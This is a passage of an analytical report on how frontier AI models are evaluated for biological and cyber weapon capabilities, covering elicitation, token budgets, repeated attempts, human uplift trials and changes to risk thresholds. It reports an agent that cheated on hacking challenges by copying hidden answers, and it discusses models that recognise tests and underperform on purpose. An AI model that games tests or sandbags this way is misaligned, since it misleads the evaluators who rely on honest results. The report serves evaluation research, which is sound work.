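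Testing also misses capabilities outside biology and cybersecurity. On part of a test of AI research skills, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 in METR's earlier testing. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between them is much larger than the gap between that model and its successor, which scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests.

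Web browsing has mattered more in biology, where much of the difficulty is finding and combining scattered information. The model in the 2024 GPT-4 trial had no browser, but ChatGPT agent did. Its clearest advantage over o3 was on questions that required searching the literature, and it did no better than o3 on virology troubleshooting. Better tools would produce this pattern even if the underlying model were no stronger. Elicitation may therefore partly explain OpenAI's first High designation, but the published results do not separate the effect of the tools from that of the model.

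In hacking tests, a gain from browsing may come from cheating. *CTFusion* (2026) describes an agent that solved 12.59% of a set of university challenges without web access and 24.07% with it. The researchers read the logs and found 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them, the agent copied the hidden string from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find that contained solutions, and saw no cheating. Browsing then gave the model almost no help. A retest that adds a browser without such precautions can make it seem that an old model had ability that earlier testing missed.

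A person can also get more from a model than an automated test does, by asking follow-up questions and noticing mistakes, but novices mostly did not in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices who used models with the models working alone. The best model alone did better on most of the tests. On a molecular biology test, for example, the model-only score was 0.492, while novices with access to models scored 0.253. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. For these tasks at least, automated scores do not much understate what a beginner could achieve with a model, and often exceed it.

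### Longer runs

Testers usually limit how long a model can work on a task by capping its tokens. For a long time the cap rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released from November 2025.

AISI and Irregular reran older and newer models with token budgets far above the usual ones. The newer models' success rates kept rising, while the older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold.

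AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies the same idea to time horizons. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also roughly 60% steeper with the larger budget.

This makes old and new verdicts hard to compare. If testers keep a low cap, they will underestimate recent models more than older ones and miss some of the progress between them. If they raise the cap when a new model arrives, their results will combine the improvement in the model with the improvement in the test. Newer models also make better use of long runs, so the two causes are difficult to separate even in principle.

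Short runs are a poor explanation for the low cyber verdicts of 2023 and 2024, because the models of that time would have gained little from longer ones. They are a better reason to distrust low verdicts on models from late 2025 onwards. The evidence on the oldest models is incomplete, though, because AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with only up to 10 million tokens, and no model it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau.

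Cost is a weak reason for a low token cap. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's set would cost about $3,550. Harder tasks cost more, and past a certain point extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular suggests finding that point by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at different budgets. The cost per success falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises once the extra spending is wasted.

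### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of twelve will succeed about 72% of the time. A tester who allows one attempt and a tester who allows twelve could therefore report very different results for the same model.

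The formula is correct for one task with a fixed chance of success, but it exaggerates the gain when applied to an average over many tasks. GPT-4o solved 30% of InterCode-CTF tasks in one attempt. If it had a 30% chance on every task, it would have solved 97% in ten attempts, but it solved 50%. Some tasks were well within its ability and others were far beyond it, and repeated attempts help little with either. They help most with tasks that a model solves occasionally.

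Testers often make more attempts than they count, so that the result depends less on luck. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, they estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each hacking challenge with o3 and reported the chance of success in 12. A challenge that o3 solved just once in 16 attempts would count as 75% solved, because a random choice of 12 attempts includes the successful one three-quarters of the time.

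Developers have not agreed on how many attempts to give a model. Wei and colleagues list 12 for o3, 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten for a test of o1 by the British and American government institutes. Google DeepMind has also varied the number between its own models. In a test of hacking skills, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and earlier models 10 to 30. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge 26% of the time in ten attempts, 60% in 30 and 78% in 50, so some of the improvement Google DeepMind recorded may have come from the additional attempts. In a test of AI research skills, one score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts.

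Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the target. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try to break it thousands of times without anyone noticing. But a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a company may notice the first attack and block the second. For attacks on targets like these, Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking set. That many attempts might be practical for searching public code but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

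### Headroom in cybersecurity and in biology

The retests and the work on longer runs suggest that earlier testing missed more capability in multi-step hacking than in biology questions. A plausible reason is that a model trying to break into a system can use extra time to make progress, because it can run its code, see that it failed and try something else. A model answering a question about a virus gets no such feedback.

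*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* provides the broadest comparison. All ten models that AISI tested on hacking challenges, going back to o3, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising the token cap from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam, another knowledge test, rose by about 12 points when the cap went from 64,000 to 5 million. None of the study's tests measures help with biological weapons.

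The gpt-oss experiment suggests the opposite. Wallace and colleagues tried hard to raise one model's capabilities in both domains, and biology improved much more than hacking. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so it reflects the limits of the starting version. Developers who already test helpful-only models with browsers have already found most of that gain. The small gain in hacking fits AISI's finding that models from before November 2025 made limited use of extra effort. How much earlier testing missed therefore depends on the model and on what the first test left out, as well as on the domain.

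Repeated attempts complicate the comparison further, because they raised scores most on knowledge tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains on mathematics and software tasks were between three and six points.

These figures count a question as solved if any of the ten answers is right, but the user still has to identify the right one. This is easy with an exploit, because it either works or it doesn't. But a novice with ten different suggestions for fixing a failed laboratory procedure might have to try each one. Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, but this did not improve results on either of the two biology tests where they tried it. Even if there is headroom in biology, it may be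 of little use to the novice whom the thresholds describe.

The form of the tests may also hide some of the headroom in biology. Many widely used biology tests consist of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, as *ABC-Bench* (2026) points out, although models now carry out whole tasks with software tools. A short question leaves little for a scaffold or a longer run to improve. If testers gave models long biological design tasks with results they could check by computer, they might find headroom closer to that in hacking. The claim that cybersecurity has more headroom is well supported for the tests developers have used, but much less certain for the underlying abilities.

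### The retests that are missing

No developer appears to have published a retest of a model it cleared in 2023 or 2024, such as GPT-4 or o1, on the full set of biology tests with no refusals, a browser, modern scaffolds and long runs. Such a retest would be the most informative check on the biology verdicts. Developers also do not appear to have published curves showing how scores on their biological weapons tests change with the token budget.

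OpenAI reran o3 on newer hacking challenges, which let it compare o3 with ChatGPT agent, but it did not measure how much improved testing methods would raise o3's scores. To measure that, a developer would need to test both the old and new models with both the old and new methods.

Suppose that better testing methods raise an old model's score from 20 to 30 and a new model's from 35 to 60. From the old model's first score to the new model's last, the increase is 40 points. Better methods account for 10 of those points if their effect is measured on the old model, and 25 if it is measured on the new one. AISI's results suggest that cyber scores now behave this way, because newer models gain more from larger budgets. If a developer publishes only the 20 and the 60, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from better methods and how much from the new model.

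Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on private tests and helpful-only versions of their models are seldom available to the public. Even a complete set of retests would leave some doubt, since *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the most a model can do. A retest could still be useful without finding that maximum. If o1 gained a great deal from the methods of 2026, its Medium rating in biology would look like a mistake, whereas almost no gain would make under-elicitation a poor explanation for the rating.

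### Models that recognise a test

Newer verdicts may be too low for a different reason. Recent models often write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could refuse, make little effort or deliberately give wrong answers, and its score would understate what it can do. Better tools and longer runs would not solve this, because they help only a model that is trying to succeed.

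A model can recognise a test without holding back. Students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A model could even score higher if it takes a hacking task for a harmless exercise and drops objections it would have raised about a real target. Testers can make tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, or train it on the task with rewards for success. None of these methods is certain to work. For example, a model may not write down why it failed.

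This source of error affects failures much more than successes. A working exploit proves ability whatever the model believed about the task, so OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity does not depend on whether the model suspected a test. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra remained below Critical in biology does depend on that, because it rests on low scores.

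## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Researchers run controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people, because a model's score when it works alone does not show this. They give all participants the same task and access to the internet, but give only some of them a model. Anthropic chose the internet for its comparison because it is the alternative that people can reach most easily.

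Almost all the published trials concern biology. The earliest, on models from 2023, found no significant uplift, but they could have detected only a very large one. Some later trials found clear gains in written work. The evidence for gains in laboratory work is still weak, even for models that developers were already treating as over their thresholds.

### Two trials of models from 2023

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a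 gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial the same month. Fifty participants were experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote five tasks covering the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored the written answers without knowing who had used the model.

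On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that models tend to write long answers and that people using the internet may not record everything they find. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save participants time.

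OpenAI gave the experts a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions and gave the students the standard version, so the trial does not establish that experts gained more than students. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and the students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that its research version might also help explain why it saw signs of uplift when RAND had not.

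### What 25 people in each group can reveal

Whether a trial can detect uplift depends on how large the uplift is compared with the ordinary variation between people. Statisticians measure that variation by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a trial will reliably detect is about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

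where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% standard for significance, and 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 people in each group, d is about 0.8. Halving it would take four times as many people.

OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. On their own, these would lower the smallest difference that a single comparison could reliably detect to 0.7 standard deviations. But OpenAI also corrected for making many comparisons, which raises that threshold. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise, the threshold would be about 1.1 standard deviations.

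If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points, the trial could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more, even without the correction. It would miss the effect about two times in three if GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.88 points. OpenAI would have needed about 80 experts in each group to detect that gain reliably, and about 1,000 students in each group to detect a gain of 0.25 points.

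A result of exactly zero would not have supported a claim of no uplift either, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data) would have run from about 0.55 standard deviations below zero to 0.55 above. RAND's trial was even less sensitive. If RAND had split its 15 teams as evenly as possible, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

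### Anthropic's planning trials in 2025

In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported two small trials of a longer task. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Outside participants scored 24% on average with only the internet and 50% with the model. Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Across both groups, scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model.

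Scores also varied more among people who had the model, with a reported spread of 21 and 20 points in their two groups, compared with 9 points in both control groups. One employee scored 91%, but no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Refusals may account for some of the variation, because the outside participants used two preview versions of the model, one designed to refuse less often, according to *Anthropic progress from our frontier red team*.

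Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each group. The control group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, and it then applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

This trial was smaller than OpenAI's but found a much larger effect. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points for both the Opus 4 group and the control group. If that is the standard deviation, the groups' average scores differ by almost three standard deviations, and a trial with even nine people per group would almost certainly detect a gap that large. The size of the uplift is much less certain. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the 2.53-fold figure runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, mostly because the control group scored so low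 that a difference of a few points in its average would change the ratio a great deal.

Expressing uplift as a multiple of the control group's score also limits how large it can be. When the control group scores 25%, a perfect score is only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk, so no result in this trial could have reached that level.

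### Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists

For its later models, Anthropic changed the participants and the task. It asked biologists with PhDs but no experience of biological weapons to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Participants had up to 16 hours. The rubric included 18 critical points, and an error on any one would make the whole procedure fail.

Anthropic published the results for three models in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, ten using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and 12 using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures.

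An average of 4.3 failures means getting about 76% of the critical points right. If every point were equally hard and mistakes were independent, fewer than 1% of protocols at that level would have no critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, and at 1.8, about 15% of protocols would have none. A modest improvement could therefore sharply raise the number of complete successes, as with multi-step cyberattacks.

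Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, with access to more tools, and averaged 4.0 failures. The biologists who worked with the model did about as well as the model alone, so most of them probably did not catch its mistakes.

Anthropic also gave ten PhD biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They considered the overall results consistent with those from earlier generations of models.

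### From ten people in a laboratory to 153

All of these trials graded writing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that measured practical work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet.

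Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three successes in the control group, but their own counts, one on the first attempt and one more later, add up to two.

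The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which made the task easier and may have reduced the difference between the groups. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. Its instructions often involved pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. They switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although users found its answers too long. They concluded that such studies should record where and how a model helps rather than aim for statistical significance.

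Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, all without safety classifiers.

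Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test combined three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was one scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells.

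Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group would succeed. Only 6.6% did, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Detecting that reliably would have taken more than 300 people in each group. The trial's groups were three times the size of OpenAI's, but its null result is also too weak to support a claim of no uplift.

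Participants with models did better on some other measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without models, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. Participants with models also finished that task about six days earlier, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks.

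Few people finished the main tasks, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The pooled result is the trial's most useful estimate of a general effect, but it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results. It suggests a modest benefit and makes an average gain much above 2.6-fold unlikely.

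### Two trials of written work in 2026

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a far larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

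The researchers reported that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

The largest difference was on a coding task, where novices scored 16.7% with only the internet and 77.8% with models. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. The expert average was 22.2%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On a long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without, probably because the researchers had already given all the participants the key scientific paper. Models also refused some participants' requests on that task. Overall, though, almost 90% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty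 with the safeguards.

Most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers considered this a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to persist with hard questions. A model makes it easy to submit a plausible answer, so part of the measured uplift may come from weak motivation among participants who worked without one. A determined attacker would presumably try harder than these participants, with or without a model.

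Amazon ran the largest trial. Gupta and colleagues analysed 527 participants, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Their scenario was an attack by one person with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

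One group wrote plans with the model from the start, and another wrote plans without it, then used it to revise them the next day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure showed a significant gain of at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four kinds, although experts judged that 19% of those made with the model contained expert-quality instruction.

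Amazon's result in biology is more informative than the early null results. By the same kind of calculation as before, the comparison between plans written with and without the model could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, before any correction for multiple comparisons. But the rule required success on two comparisons, so a model could help with one kind of work and still not meet it. In chemistry, for example, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans without meeting the full standard. The finding of no material uplift in biology means that the model did not pass this test, but it may still have provided a smaller gain.

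### The gap between planning and laboratory work

Differences between the models are unlikely to explain why the written trials and the laboratory trial of 153 people had different results. The kind of work is a better explanation. Hong's participants and the novices in the computer-based trial used several of the same models, including o3 and models from the Gemini 2.5 series, and both trials recruited people with little biological experience. Yet access to models multiplied the virology test score by more than five, while a gain of more than 2.6 times on a typical laboratory task is unlikely.

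A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which models cannot easily convey in text. The participants' views partly support this, as both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

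But tacit knowledge cannot explain the whole gap. Growing cells requires sterile technique and skill at judging whether the cells are healthy, and more than half of the participants managed it without a model. Assembling DNA was harder, even though much of that task is choosing the right fragments and chemicals, which a person can do at a computer. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

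Some of the gap therefore comes from errors that novices cannot recognise, and better models could reduce it without anyone becoming more skilled at the bench. An experienced biologist might already catch these errors. The published laboratory trials tested the kind of novices described in the developers' thresholds but included no experienced biologists, although OpenAI's outside testers had thought that people with some training would benefit most from ChatGPT agent. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that uplift may depend on how much a user already knows.

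Even a large gain in the laboratory would not mean that someone could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and carry out the whole process. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and might be better at using models than the participants, who had received four hours of training. Anthropic has said that experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and it has funded longer studies of the question.

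### Few trials of help with cyberattacks

The clearest example in cybersecurity is a trial that Meta ran for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Participants tried to complete a four-phase attack within an hour, once with a language model and once without. With the model, inexperienced attackers completed 22% more phases (39 versus 32), while skilled attackers completed 6% fewer on average. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.34 and p = 0.75), and no inexperienced attacker finished all four phases. Meta warned that the design might have biased the results and drew no firm conclusion about uplift.

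In a related study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people got better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model, but detecting intrusions is a defensive task. Another, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed a novice learning to solve capture-the-flag challenges with AI assistance and compared the novice's results with those of people who had attempted a national competition. This is useful evidence about learning, but it doesn't show how the same novice would have done without AI.

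The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could help cybersecurity specialists with real tasks. Anthropic reported that the testing uncovered new flaws in widely available and commercial software, but did not report how the specialists would have performed without the model. The evidence that untrained people can now produce working exploits is also incomplete, because it comes largely from the Anthropic engineers who left Mythos Preview running overnight.

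Trials with people are also less necessary in cybersecurity, where testers can check a model's own attacks directly. If a model can complete an attack alone, a novice may need to do little more than start it. Trials would still be valuable for models that cannot, because they could show whether a beginner can correct the model when it fails and how much time it saves an expert.

### Whether uplift rose with newer models

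The table lists the biology results in order of publication. For the virus protocols, a lower number is better.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models from 2023 | 15 teams | Attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts | Written tasks | 0.88 points higher out of 10; not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, with refusals | 50 students | Written tasks | 0.25 points higher out of 10; not significant |
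| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside participants and staff | Acquisition plan | 50% against 24%; 57% against 27% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 per group | Acquisition plan | 42% against 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Acquisition plan | 63% against 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 biologists with the model, 11 without | Virus protocol | 5.6 critical failures with the model |
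| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | o1 | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 biologists with the model | Virus protocol | 6.6 critical failures with the model |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% against 6.6%; not significant |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | Several, including o3 | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | About 17% against 5% |
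| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Virus protocol | 4.3 critical failures with the model |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Unreleased Amazon model | 139 novices (biology only) | Attack plan | No material uplift |

The trials that found large gains used newer models than the trials of January 2024, but they also gave people more time, set different tasks and usually removed more of the models' refusals. OpenAI's participants typically spent about three hours on five tasks, using a model that had no tools. Anthropic's participants had up to two days to work on one plan, and could use the model's research tools. No later trial included a group using GPT-4, so it is impossible to tell from the published results how much of the larger gains came from better models and how much from better conditions.

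The headline multiples are not comparable either. The 4.16-fold figure for novices at a computer is an odds ratio, unlike the 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4. If we treat Anthropic's percentage scores as success rates and convert them to an odds ratio, the figure for Opus 4 becomes about 5.1, so which trial appears to have found more uplift depends on the measure.

The best evidence that newer models gave more help comes from Anthropic's acquisition trials. People with Opus 4 outscored people with Sonnet 4 on the same task by 21 points, though some of that difference may be because Anthropic used an early and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Deloitte had also updated its rubric since the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, which lowered that model's uplift from about 2.1 to 1.53. Under the new rubric, the uplift with Opus 4 was 2.53. Comparing the originally published figures would show less than half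 that increase.

The results for the virus protocols are less consistent. The people using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days, while the Opus 4.5 group had four days. The people using Mythos Preview then did better than both groups. With only 10 or 12 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad participants could also have changed how the groups ranked.

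These trials are evidence that models' help with written planning really increased between early and mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence that novices' success in the laboratory rose over the same period, because nobody has repeated a laboratory trial with successive models.

### Why trials lag behind releases

Large trials take longer than the intervals between new models, so by the time a careful laboratory study is public, developers have already replaced the models it tested. GPT-5 came out six weeks into Hong's trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the trial ended in August 2025. The results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The Los Alamos results on o1 appeared about a year after that model's release.

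Recruiting and grading take much of the effort. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and needed dozens of specialists to assess their plans. Studies of dangerous subjects also require ethical review, background checks and secure computers. OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people partly because every participant would learn something about making biological weapons. Each participant's tasks covered different agents, so that nobody could combine the answers into one complete method.

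Perhaps for these reasons, few developers run such trials for each new model. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic among seven developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models. Anthropic keeps its trials short and small enough to finish around a release, but even these can be difficult to complete in time. It had only initial results for Sonnet 4 when it published the model's system card. For Mythos Preview, it ran the trials on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities.

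A developer can therefore run a small trial before release or a large one long afterwards. The small trial can detect a dramatic gain in planning but will usually miss a moderate one. It also lasts only a few days, which is too short to show whether a beginner can learn laboratory work.

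## How the written thresholds changed

Developers rewrote their thresholds several times between 2023 and 2026, so some of the higher risk ratings could reflect a new definition of danger. A threshold for weapons specifies who gets help, what they get help with, what the help is compared with, and how much harm could follow. A revision can change any of these, and some revisions made the threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another.

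The table compares the main versions. Only the words in quotation marks are the developers' own.

| Threshold | Earlier version | Later version | Verdict of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | 2023: novices create a threat, or experts develop a novel one | 2025: novices create a known threat | Harder |
| OpenAI High, biology | 2023: no baseline year in the definition | 2025: compared with the tools of 2021 | Easier as AI improves |
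| OpenAI High, cyber | 2023: exploits for hardened targets, or whole attacks from a detailed strategy | 2025: attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or exploits for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Easier |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | 2023: unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a general goal | 2025: the same | No change |
| Anthropic, known weapons | 2023: a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse | 2024: significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Harder |
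| Anthropic, known weapons | 2025: includes radiological and nuclear weapons | 2026: only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Harder |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | February 2026: help for "moderately resourced" attackers | May 2026: "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Harder |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | February 2026: damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | May 2026: damage "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier |
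| Anthropic, cyber | 2025: a described ability, but no settled threshold | 2026: none | No formal verdict in either version |
| Google DeepMind, biology and related weapons | Early 2025: significant help for attackers with few resources | Late 2025: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Probably harder |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored each model with and without safeguards, and could release it only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium and began to assign High and Critical based on a model's abilities alone. It can now release a model rated High if the safeguards are good enough.

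Under its first framework, OpenAI could have released a dangerous model with good safeguards and a final score of Medium, but it would now rate the same model High. It also can no longer report a gradual rise in risk below High. In 2024, its biology rating rose from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1 within four months, but under the current framework both models would fall below High.

The definition of High in biology became narrower. In 2023, a model could qualify by helping someone with basic training create a weapon, or by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. The 2025 definition covers only models that help novices create known threats. Novel threats now count only towards Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous. A model that helped experts develop a moderately dangerous new agent could therefore have been High in 2023 but might now be below both levels.

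However, OpenAI also added the comparison with the tools of 2021. Suppose that 10% of novices would succeed at some step with those tools, 25% with AI models already on the market, and 27% with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points under OpenAI's comparison, but only two over the models already on the market. The fixed baseline therefore makes High easier to reach as AI improves, and a rival's release cannot bring a model back below High. OpenAI considers other developers when it assesses overall risk, as Anterola and colleagues note, but not in this definition.

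ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, would probably have received the same rating under the 2023 wording. Outside experts had found that it gave no significant help with designing novel threats, so it would not have qualified on that ground. OpenAI would have faced the same uncertainty about novices under either definition. OpenAI had also described deep research as "on the cusp" of High under the first framework and said the same of o3 under the second, so the new wording apparently did not change its view of how close its models were to the threshold.

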